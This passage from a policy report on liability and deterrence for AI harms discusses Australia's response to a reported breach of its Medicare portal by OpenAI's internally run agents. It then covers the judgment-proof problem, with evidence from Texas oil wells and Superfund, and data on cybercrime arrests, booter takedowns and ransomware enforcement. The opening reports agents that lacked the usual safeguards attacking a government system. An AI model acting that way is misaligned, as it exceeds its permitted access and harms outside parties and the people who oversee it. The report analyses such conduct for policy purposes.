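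Ministers also called the harm relatively minor, and OpenAI had reported it to them itself, though late and clumsily. If a company were charged on the strength of its own report, other developers would learn the lesson that Ramakrishnan fears. The search that found the breach was also expensive. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) put the cost of reviewing the data on OpenAI's agents' attacks at more than US$500,000 a day. Each further incident the company finds risks angering another government.

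OpenAI now looks unlikely to face legal punishment for the breach. In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there would "obviously be legal consequences", and a taskforce was to weigh a law-enforcement response. Services Australia, which runs the portal, would not say whether it would go to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a report on a website that tracks AI incidents, the Guardian reported on 10 November that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

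A civil suit would not fill the gap. The government's loss seems to consist mainly of staff time, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic losses in negligence cases. Product liability is also a poor fit because OpenAI was running the agent internally and had not sold it. Ramakrishnan counts internal use among the situations that product liability does not properly cover. The proposed duty for models that behave like serious wrongdoers would give Australia a claim, but only for the small loss it suffered.

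The government's response is to change the criminal law. The review recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent that conduct. Australia already has an offence with this structure for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Such an offence does not require proof of a guilty mind. It is close to negligence with a criminal penalty, so courts would again have to decide what steps are reasonable. In the Medicare case, they could have considered that the agent had internet access and lacked the usual safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have violated the new laws.

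The size of the penalty is also undecided. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) reports that the government's planned fines for social media companies, of up to A$109.2 million, may serve as a benchmark, and suggests that such a sum would hardly trouble the largest AI firms. Walsh said it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. In Becker's model, however, the offender's wealth matters less than the gain from the offence. A one in ten chance of being fined A$109.2 million is an expected fine of about A$11 million. That should persuade even a trillion-dollar company to buy a monitoring system that costs less and would let it avoid the fine, but not to delay a model by three months if the delay would cost it a billion.

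The review also proposed protection for developers that report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use what a company tells it about a cyber attack. This addresses the incentive to stay ignorant, but it conflicts with the new offence. If the protection is broad, a company can avoid punishment by reporting, but if it is narrow, a company that finds in its own records a breach no victim has noticed will again have reason to keep quiet. The government has accepted both recommendations and plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

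## Defendants who cannot pay for the harm

OpenAI can pay any sum the Raines are likely to win, but most individuals who misuse an AI model could never pay for the harm they can do with it. Many of the small companies that build services on models could not either, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any developer could pay. Victims then go uncompensated, and the threat of damages is a much weaker deterrent.

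### What limited assets do to incentives

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) adds the injurer's assets to the accident model described earlier. Somebody who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as a liability of $30,000. If assets y are smaller than the loss L, the party's expected cost under strict liability is x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care and p(x) is the chance of an accident.

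A workshop owner with $30,000 might have a 10% chance each year of starting a fire that does $100,000 of damage to the neighbours. Taking $2,000 worth of care would cut that chance to 5%. This would save the neighbours $5,000 on average, so the owner ought to take the care. But it would lower the owner's expected liability by only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so the owner doesn't take it. In Shavell's model, parties with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth.

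The owner may also run a workshop that should have closed. Without the effort to be careful, the owner's expected liability is $3,000 a year, so a workshop that earns $5,000 looks worth keeping. Its full expected cost is $10,000, or $7,000 if the owner is careful, both more than it earns. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, simply because it can't lose more than $100 million.

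Such parties also have little reason to buy insurance. At a fair price, full cover for the workshop would cost $10,000 a year, and $7,000 of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the neighbours. Owners who dislike risk and have enough wealth to protect will still buy it, but below a certain level of wealth nobody will. For this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, argues that such parties will insure only if the law compels them.

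### Why negligence keeps more of the incentive

The workshop owner's effort makes a ruinous judgment less likely under strict liability, but under negligence it removes the liability altogether, provided that it meets the court's standard of reasonable care. The owner therefore makes the effort under negligence, because it costs $2,000 and eliminates the whole $3,000 of expected liability.

With these figures, owners take proper care under strict liability only if they have more than $40,000, but under negligence they do so if they have at least $20,000. An owner with only $10,000 is careless under both rules. Shavell proved the general result that, under negligence, parties start taking proper care at a level of wealth that is below the loss they could cause and at which they would take less care under strict liability.

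Ramakrishnan applies this to AI using the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose a safety regime that costs $10 million, $50 million or $200 million. The table shows what each choice costs society, and what it costs the developer on average under strict liability if the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion.

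| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

The developer picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one costs another $150 million and reduces expected harm by $800 million, but it reduces the developer's expected liability by only $20 million.

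Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant reason to go beyond the basic regime, but the figures only partly support this. If courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer upgrades, because it can spend $50 million and owe nothing, while the basic regime costs it $60 million. But if courts insist on the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the developer does better to stay with the basic regime and risk bankruptcy, so the stricter standard leads to less precaution. On these numbers, a developer needs about $30 billion before it will meet the comprehensive standard under negligence, compared with about $37.5 billion before it would choose that regime under strict liability, so negligence has a smaller advantage than the contrast between the two rules suggests.

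The incentive shrinks further if juries are unpredictable. The calculation assumed that a developer with the advanced regime was certain to escape liability. If a jury would excuse that developer only half the time, and would never excuse one with the basic regime, the advanced regime costs $62.5 million on average and the developer goes back to the basic one. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the strength of the incentive depends on how closely the court's idea of reasonable care follows the actual reductions in risk. Courts would probably struggle to follow those reductions closely for a kind of catastrophe that no court has seen.

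Ramakrishnan also argues that liability rules affect who has influence inside a company. Under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best testing practices gives them some protection from ruin. Strict liability removes that protection, so lawyers and compliance staff lose influence to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less cautious by temperament. This is plausible, though a lawyer could still point out that testing makes a ruinous event less likely.

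Under a negligence rule, victims receive nothing if the developer took reasonable care and the catastrophe happened anyway. Strict liability would give them at most $5 billion towards $200 billion of losses, or 2.5 cents on the dollar. The further the harm exceeds the developer's assets, the smaller the share of losses strict liability would cover, so a court gives up proportionally less compensation by choosing negligence, which deters better here.

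### Texas oil wells

Oil drilling offers an unusually good test of whether real companies behave as the theory predicts. When a well stops producing, its operator has to seal, or "plug", it so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater or leak methane. Many operators are too small to pay for this. In Texas around 2000, one operator in five earned less than about $27,000 a year from its wells. When an operator goes bankrupt without plugging a well, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state becomes responsible for it.

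In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every drilling operator to hold a bond, in effect an insurance policy for environmental costs beyond its own means. Insurers set the premium based on the operator's ability to cover those costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) measured the rule's effects using its staggered introduction. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so some operators came under the rule months before otherwise similar ones.

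The rule drove out small operators. Boomhower reports in the study's *Online Appendix* that it raised the share of operators leaving the industry in the year of the change by 5 to 7 percentage points. Among the smallest fifth, 28.3% left that year, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share was nearly unchanged, going from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smallest 80% of operators also cut output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

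| Outcome | Change, all operators | Change, smallest 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among operators that left | −65% | −76% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | −25% | −33% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases) per active rig | −69% | No separate estimate |

The result for orphan wells is the most convincing, because the drop was sharp and came among firms that could not have paid, as the theory predicts. The blowout figure is the least reliable. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so the estimate compares statewide totals before and after the law. The estimated drop shrinks to 51% when Louisiana, which had no such reform, is used as a comparison. Boomhower also checked every other drilling rule that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

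The law made operators pay in advance for some of the harm that bankruptcy had allowed them to leave to other people, without increasing any operator's liability. Much of the improvement came from operators quitting, which fits Shavell's point that judgment-proof parties do too much of a risky activity and do it too carelessly.

The reform did not end the problem. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 Texas wells still had no established owner because the company had gone bankrupt or no longer existed. State law also let companies put off plugging their wells indefinitely.

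A company that can pay may also pass its liabilities to one that can't. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Wells that earned little changed hands most often and tended to go to smaller firms. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The gap was about 9 points between wells that went from large firms to small ones and wells that large firms kept.

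Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since small firms can have lower running costs and may keep a poor well going for longer. But transferred wells produced about as much afterwards as wells that were not transferred. Avoiding the plugging bill, typically $20,000 to $180,000 per well, very likely played some part.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

Limited liability can protect even a rich company from paying for harm its subsidiary causes. A company's owners normally lose no more than they put into it, and this also applies when the owner is another company. If a subsidiary causes more harm than it can pay for, its parent can usually let it go bankrupt.

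Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied how this protection became stronger in one area of American law. Under the 1980 law known as Superfund, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, even long after a plant has closed. The average clean-up on the agency's priority list costs $43 million, and some cost billions. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. Some held the parent liable if it had controlled the subsidiary, or could have. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. That year, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, so a parent now has to pay only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting plant itself.

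The ruling changed little in regions that already had the narrow test, so plants there served as a comparison group. Akey and Appel used the EPA's records of toxic releases from 1994 to 2003 and compared plants with others that had the same parent or released the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison group. Releases did not rise at plants without a parent company, so another regional change is unlikely to explain the increase.

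The plants made 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and processes that would have limited waste, but they did not produce more goods or hire more people. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less solvent, as the theory predicts, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%.

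A rise of 5% to 9% is modest for so large a change in who pays. One probable reason is that a separate federal law still regulated waste at working plants, so liability was not the only restraint. The EPA may also have become less willing to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency once it had less hope of recovering money from their parent companies. If so, the estimate reflects weaker enforcement as well as the parents' own response to the change.

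### Individual users, and whether prison fills the gap

Damages are a weak threat to an individual who uses an AI model to commit a serious crime. Someone with $10,000 in savings who causes $10 million of harm can pay at most a thousandth of it. Imprisonment doesn't depend on wealth, and Shavell describes it as a way to influence people who would be careless if they could lose only their assets.

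The threat of prison can make a large difference for deliberate crimes. Suppose a person with $10,000 could earn $20,000 from a scam run with a chatbot, with a 10% chance of getting caught. If the only penalty is losing the savings and the proceeds, the expected loss is $3,000, so the scam is worthwhile. Adding a prison term that the person would give $250,000 to avoid raises the expected loss to $28,000, which is enough to deter the scam. But this works only if the chance of conviction is reasonably high. At 2%, the expected loss with the same prison term is $5,600, well below the $20,000 gain.

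The threat of prison does much less to prevent carelessness. Most serious offences require intent or recklessness, so a user who gives a software agent too much access to a network, without realising what it might do, has probably committed no serious crime. The only threat is a civil suit, which a penniless user can ignore. Punishment also has a maximum. A person who already faces life in prison for one murder has little more to lose by killing a thousand people, just as a bankrupt person has little more to lose from a larger damages award. Longer sentences would add little deterrence, as Nagin's review showed.

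Unlike damages, prison also costs the state money and gives the victims nothing. Shavell treats that cost as a reason to use prison sparingly.

### Small deployers

The Texas evidence applies most directly to small companies that build services on other companies' models. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal advice as "a classic judgment-proof problem", because early-stage companies with limited funds often provide it. Such a start-up can advise as many people as a large law firm with far fewer assets.

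A start-up with $3 million might use an AI system to give 50,000 people legal advice. A serious fault in the system would cost each of them $1,000, or $50 million in all. Testing would cost $1 million and cut the chance of a fault from 20% to 10%, which would save the users $5 million on average. Under strict liability, testing would save the start-up only $300,000, because it can lose no more than its $3 million. Under negligence, where testing could clear it of liability, the saving would be at most $600,000. Like the workshop owner with $10,000, the start-up has too little to lose for either rule to make it test.

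In practice, the start-up's expected liability would be even lower. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* points out that providers often limit their liability by contract, and that people who turn to AI because they can't afford a lawyer can't easily sue over its mistakes. A start-up still has other reasons to be careful, since a scandal could drive away customers and investors. But a company that expects to run out of money within a year has less reason to protect its reputation than one that expects to operate for decades.

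The oil-well transfers suggest that a developer that doesn't want to offer a risky service itself could also license its model to small companies that will. The company the victims dealt with might then have no money left, leaving them only the harder claim against the developer.

### Frontier developers and catastrophes

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that limited assets matter for wealthy firms only when the harm is enormous, and this applies to the largest AI developers. Their assets have grown well beyond the $5 billion in Ramakrishnan's example. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand.

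In that example, a company with $131 billion would choose the comprehensive regime even under strict liability, because it would cost the company about $331 million on average, including expected damages, compared with $705 million for the advanced regime. So the example no longer shows that a leading developer would be careless about a $200 billion harm, if the developer calculates as in the model. The richest developers now have good reason to avoid many catastrophes that would bankrupt a small company many times over.

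But the same gap appears at a larger scale. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. The developer can lose at most $131 billion, so its expected liability under strict liability is $1.31 billion in both cases. It therefore picks the more profitable release, which adds $40 billion of expected harm. Under negligence, the safer release might count as reasonable care and save the developer the $1.31 billion. The developer would then choose the safer release only if the riskier one earned less than $1.31 billion in extra profit, and a few months' lead over a rival could be worth more.

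Anthropic has told investors in its IPO filing that such harms are possible. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the filing also warns that insurers may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the losses. Companies list even remote risks in these filings to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

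If a developer collapsed, its owners would lose the whole value of the company, including profits they expect years from now, so the threat is stronger than the $131 billion in cash suggests. But that figure overstates what victims could collect. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the company collapsed, its suppliers could claim for broken contracts, and victims would have to share what was left with them. Asbestos suits have already bankrupted many American manufacturers, including large ones.

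No study has measured how a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars behaves when it could cause more harm than it can pay for, and the pollution evidence is only a partial substitute. In Texas, even the largest fifth of operators included firms with little more than $1 million in annual revenue. That group did not respond to the bond rule, presumably because most of its firms could already pay for their wells. By the same reasoning, the threat of ordinary lawsuits should influence a large AI developer, but in a trillion-dollar catastrophe the developer would be like the smallest drillers, unable to pay for the harm. The theory should still apply to AI developers because it depends on the ratio of harm to assets. The size of the effect may differ, because orphan wells and toxic waste are common enough for managers to plan for, while a catastrophe that has never happened is easy to leave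 out of a budget. However, managers might be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, which gives them a reason for care that a distant waste dump does not.

The Superfund study gives the best reason to doubt that size alone makes companies careful. Subsidiaries of publicly traded parents increased their pollution by about 17%, roughly three times the effect for the whole sample. Akey and Appel traced the increase to firms where executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, as it does with stock options. *Bestfoods* concerned Superfund, but ordinary corporate law protects parents in much the same way. An AI developer that moved its most dangerous work into a separate subsidiary could limit its potential losses to that subsidiary's assets, unless a court found that it had abused the corporate form or had itself been careless.

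## Offenders who are not caught: the record of cybercrime enforcement

Prison can deter a fraudster who has no money, but in the chatbot scam above it stopped doing so once the chance of conviction fell to 2%. For many online crimes, the chance is probably even lower. Police have tried for years to raise it, and researchers have measured what happened afterwards. The researchers' studies are the closest existing record of how punishment affects people who can attack strangers from a distance, as many who misuse AI will.

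### Why online offenders escape

To make an arrest, investigators have to link an internet address or a payment to a named person. Offenders can hide their address with a virtual private network, which relays their traffic through someone else's computer, or with the Tor browser, which relays it through several. They can also take payment in cryptocurrency, through accounts that carry no name.

Many cybercrime offenders don't try to hide. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, logged visits to websites that had sold cyberattacks before police seized the sites. Only about 2% of the visits came through a public relay, and none came through Tor. Police could probably have traced many of these customers, but they tend to pursue the sellers because they believe most buyers are minors. Some offenders are not caught because the police have more important cases.

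Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues (2024) point out in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* that attackers may live in countries that are unlikely to prosecute them. Often these countries have not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that gives its members a common legal framework for prosecuting cybercrime. If such a country also refuses to extradite, the chance of punishment is close to zero until the offender travels abroad.

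Police also never hear of most offences. According to Eoyang, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *To Catch a Hacker*, a report for the American think tank Third Way, the FBI has estimated that fraud victims report only 15% of the crimes against them. Among companies' reasons for not reporting, Fuller (2025), in *Report Calls for Creation of National Information Clearinghouse for Cybercrime Data*, a news release on a study by the US National Academies, mentions reluctance to look vulnerable and worries about liability. A bank that has lost customers' data, for instance, may not tell the police about the hacker because it fears that customers will blame its defences and sue, so civil liability can hinder criminal enforcement.

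### Three arrests per thousand complaints

Eoyang and colleagues estimated how often American police catch cybercriminals by dividing arrests by reported incidents for 2016. No public database counted the arrests, so they pieced a total together. State and local police had recorded 581 arrests for "hacking/computer invasion", and the Secret Service had made 251. The FBI had stopped publishing its own figure, so they assumed that it made about as many arrests as in the two previous years, when it made 105 and 49. They put the total at 871 to 927. (The parts add up to ten more than that, which makes no real difference.)

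For the number of incidents, they used the 298,728 complaints the public made that year to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). This gave a rate of 0.31%, or about three arrests for every 1,000 reported incidents. Allowing for unreported crimes, they thought the real rate might be closer to 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

These figures are old, and they were rough even for 2016. The arrests are mostly for hacking, while the complaints cover every kind of online crime. An officer who arrests an online fraudster may well record the offence as fraud, which leaves the arrest out of the count. Eoyang and colleagues judged that up to 193,700 of the complaints could credibly be called breaches or attempted breaches. Dividing by that number instead of by all complaints raises the rate to about 0.5%.

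A bigger problem is that one arrest can account for hundreds of complaints. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a raid on a call centre in Noida, India, in which police arrested six people for defrauding more than 600 Americans. That is more than 100 victims per arrest, although the police may have caught all the main offenders. Eoyang and colleagues compared their rate with the 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes that American police clear, but their rate is based on the number of people arrested, not the number of crimes solved. The share of online crimes that police solve could be several times 0.3%.

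The chance of arrest per crime also understates the risk to a career criminal. Someone who commits 100 offences, each with an independent 0.3% chance of arrest, has about a 26% chance of being arrested. But the offender keeps the proceeds of many crimes, so each further one can still be worth committing. The average loss per complaint in 2025 was $20,699. If the offender keeps all of it and faces a 0.3% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be as bad for the offender as losing $6.9 million to cancel out the gain. Even if the true chance is 3%, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing $690,000, well above the $250,000 that the earlier example put on a prison term.

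The number of complaints has more than tripled since 2016. The FBI received 1,008,597 in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% in a year. If American police still made only about 900 arrests a year, that would now be fewer than one per 1,000 complaints, and they would need about 3,000 to match the 2016 rate. They may well have made more than 900. Americans also filed more than 80,000 complaints about call-centre fraud in 2025, and the FBI helped Indian police make about 175 arrests that year through 13 joint operations.

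The data are too poor to say whether enforcement has improved. According to Fuller, the National Academies found that at least 13 federal agencies collect cybercrime data in relative isolation and without shared definitions. The agencies don't agree on what to count, so the theft of a company's customer records could be counted as having one victim or several million. The Academies recommended a national clearinghouse for the data and a common set of categories for the FBI to adopt.

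### Raids on attack-for-hire sites

Because police statistics are weak, the best evidence on enforcement comes from crimes that leave traces whether or not anyone reports them. One is the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for $10 to $20 a month to customers who need no technical skill. Teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams and disconnect opponents from online games.

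*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy computers to measure booter attacks. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured machines that amplify it. The decoys imitated these machines and recorded the intended victims. The researchers modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and seasonal patterns such as school holidays. In five periods, attacks fell significantly below the expected level, and the researchers matched each period to an event.

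| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| UK court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the biggest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences a creator of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
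| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The largest fall in attacks followed a sentencing, but Collier and colleagues put little weight on it, because other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. Several other sentences had no visible effect, including 24 months' detention for the 19-year-old who ran a booter called Titaniumstresser. *Prevention better than cure*, a University of Cambridge release about the research, reports that arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks. Sentences had no widespread effect, because a sentence in one country did not affect attackers in another.

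The researchers looked for falls in attacks first and then for events that might explain them. Their timeline held more than a dozen events in five years, so a fall could fairly easily be matched to an unrelated event. The differences between countries are more persuasive evidence. After the Webstresser raid, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia. In the Netherlands they rose by 146%, probably in revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

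The cheapest intervention, at a few thousand pounds, did surprisingly well. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters and warned them that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been climbing throughout 2017. They stopped climbing when the adverts began, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Attacks on British targets began climbing again a few months after the adverts ended. The campaign seems to have deterred newcomers more than it changed the habits of existing customers. Vu and colleagues note that similar adverts in other European countries later had mixed short-term effects.

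In December 2022 the police tried again on a much larger scale. The FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and prosecutors charged six people in the United States. Police seized another 11 booters in May 2023, nine of them for the second time. The NCA also ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Vu and colleagues compared four independent records of attacks, including two networks of decoys and the running totals that booters publish to advertise themselves.

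After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours, but they drew 80–90% fewer visitors than before. The total number of attacks fell by 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. That drop may overstate the raid's effect, since attacks often dip around Christmas. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, typically within two days, and that wave had no significant effect on the number of attacks. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that sites reported, survived both waves.

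### Raids on ransomware groups

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Many groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them on a "leak page", a website that lists victims who have not paid. Meurs and colleagues used these pages to track 134 groups and 12,250 victims up to March 2024. They then searched for actions against the groups, such as arrests, sanctions, leak page seizures, cryptocurrency freezes and the release of free decryption keys, and found 29.

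Twelve of the 29 actions, including four of the seven arrests and four of the five sanctions, came after the group had already stopped or changed its name. Of the other 17, seven were followed by the end of the group's activity, two by a change of name, and eight by neither. Some groups, including Cl0p and LockBit, appear more than once among the 17, so the figures count actions, not groups.

Seizing the leak page seems to have worked best. The targeted group stopped after five of the eight actions that included a seizure, but after only two of the other nine. Nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts whom the researchers interviewed had expected such seizures to be symbolic. Arresting minor members did little. In June 2021 police arrested six people who had reportedly laundered money for Cl0p. The group had listed 66 victims by then and went on to list 464 more.

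Nobody knows how many of the seven endings would have happened without police action. Meurs and colleagues tested whether the number of groups that stopped differed from zero, which is a weak test because ransomware brands often disappear. They cite an estimate that the average strain in 2022 lasted only 70 days. A fair test would compare the groups that police acted against with similar groups that they left alone. The follow-up was also short for some groups, since police acted against LockBit only shortly before the data end.

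### Deterrence or disruption

Much of the apparent disagreement between the booter and ransomware studies comes from what they counted. Of the booters that police seized in the first wave, 48% never returned, which is close to the 41% of ransomware actions after which the group stopped. The booter researchers also counted attacks across the whole market, and found that they recovered because customers went elsewhere or new sellers opened. Meurs and colleagues looked at whether each group survived, so their results don't show whether other groups took over a stopped group's share of the victims.

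A booter can reopen under a new domain within hours, and some operators keep spare domains for the purpose. A ransomware group loses more when it has to start again under a new name, because it has to persuade victims that it will return their files.

Police raids can reduce crime both by deterring people and by disrupting offenders, which means taking away something they need, such as a server or a marketplace. Disruption lasts until the offenders replace what they lost. Deterrence should also affect offenders whom the raid never touched, and it should last as long as they remember the raid.

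Most of what these researchers measured looks like disruption. Attacks fell when sites went down and recovered as customers found other sites, and distant court sentences had little effect. There are also some signs of deterrence, though not enough to keep attacks from recovering. Several booters closed voluntarily in the weeks before the first wave. After it, one operator wrote that the business was too risky and that more police action was coming. Vu and colleagues also found that HackForums users, who five years earlier had mostly talked about British police's lack of skill, now talked more about the danger of arrest.

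Collier and colleagues doubt that the British adverts worked by deterrence in the classical sense, and think they undermined a widespread belief that booting was harmless and practically legal. But in Becker's terms, someone who thinks an act is legal expects no penalty, so telling them it is illegal raises the expected penalty above zero. Either way, the adverts reached people before they had bought an attack, just as the street police in the experiments Nagin reviewed reached people before they had offended.

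### One case from attack to sentence

Even when police do reach a serious offender across borders, it can take years. Greig (2026), in *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea*, describes the case of Artem Stryzhak, a Ukrainian who lived in Barcelona. Throughout 2021 he attacked organisations in the United States, Canada and Australia with the Nefilim group's ransomware, and paid its administrators 20% of the ransoms. In October 2021 he joined another group, Hive, which attacked hospitals during the pandemic, and he stayed until an FBI operation broke it up in January 2023.

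Spanish police arrested him in June 2024, and Spain extradited him to the United States the following April. He pleaded guilty in December 2025 and received a 70-month sentence, which Greig reported on 27 October 2026. The sentence came about five years after the Nefilim attacks and more than two years after the arrest. The case was comparatively easy because he lived in a country that extradites to the United States and did not go to trial.

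The delay left Stryzhak free to work for Hive for 15 months after he began attacking for Nefilim, and free for another 17 months after Hive closed. Meurs and colleagues count Hive among the groups that stopped, which is correct for the group but is little evidence of what its members did afterward. If Stryzhak had joined a third group in 2023, their data would still have counted Hive as stopped.

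The courts have so far punished a man who paid a fee to use the Nefilim ransomware. His co-defendant Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, whom prosecutors describe as an administrator of Nefilim and accuse of collecting such fees, is still at large. Prosecutors also accuse him of running two other ransomware operations, and the US government has offered $11 million for information on his whereabouts.

### What to expect for AI-assisted crime

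The FBI classed 22,364 of the complaints it received in 2025 as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses, and their average loss, about $40,000, was nearly twice the overall average. The true number of AI-related cases is probably higher, because victims often cannot tell whether AI wrote a message or imitated a voice. The high average may partly reflect which victims notice that AI was used.

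If AI lets each offender attack more people and police numbers stay the same, the chance of arrest per crime will fall, and so will the expected sanction. AI may also bring in people who lacked the skill to commit these crimes, much as booters did. These newcomers may be the easiest to deter. Most booter customers did not hide their addresses, and the British campaign seems to have deterred people who were still considering using a booter. The company behind a hosted model could show a similar warning when a user asks for help with an attack, though the evidence for such warnings comes largely from one campaign against one minor crime. Experienced criminals in countries that do not extradite have little reason to heed them.

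Takedowns also require a service that police can shut down. Seizing a website that sells access to a criminal AI tool will probably scatter its customers for a few weeks, but police cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

AI could help investigators as well. Much of their work is matching complaints, bank accounts, internet addresses and seized messages, which software can do much faster than people. A 2025 case shows how valuable a match can be. In March the FBI asked a bank to freeze an account after a fraud victim in Missouri complained. In April a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier warning, the receiving bank checked with the sending bank, which recalled the money.

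Faster investigation would improve only some of the steps that lead to punishment, and it would not shorten extradition hearings. Suppose victims report one crime in six, investigators identify the offender in 10% of those cases, police can arrest 30% of the people identified, and courts convict 60% of those arrested. The chance that a crime leads to a conviction is then 0.3%. If AI tripled the rate of identification, the chance would rise to 0.9%. Even if AI identified the offender in every reported case, the chance would be only 3%, because most victims would still not report the crime and most offenders would still be abroad.

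AI would help police more against offenders who live in the same country and take few precautions, because the main obstacle to catching them is often police time, which AI could save. If most of the new criminals AI creates are amateurs like the booter customers, better investigation could deter a good share of them once they notice that the risk has changed. HackForums users took about five years and several rounds of raids to notice.

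Faster tracing would also help police stop a theft while it is under way. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze the money in 3,900 cases and saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The amount saved was only about 3% of all reported losses, partly because a freeze works only if the money has not moved on. Criminals are also automating, and a single takeover of a victim's bank account can now involve 50 or more transfers to different banks at once.

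All of this helps most against crimes committed in series. When police and others took down a group's leak page, they did so on average 197 days after the group first listed a victim, and arrests came after 399 days. Shortening those times would protect later victims, and stolen payments can sometimes be recovered. But faster investigation cannot prevent irreversible harm by an attacker who needs to succeed only once, unless someone notices the preparations.

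## Recorded use of hosted models and untraceable use of open-weight models

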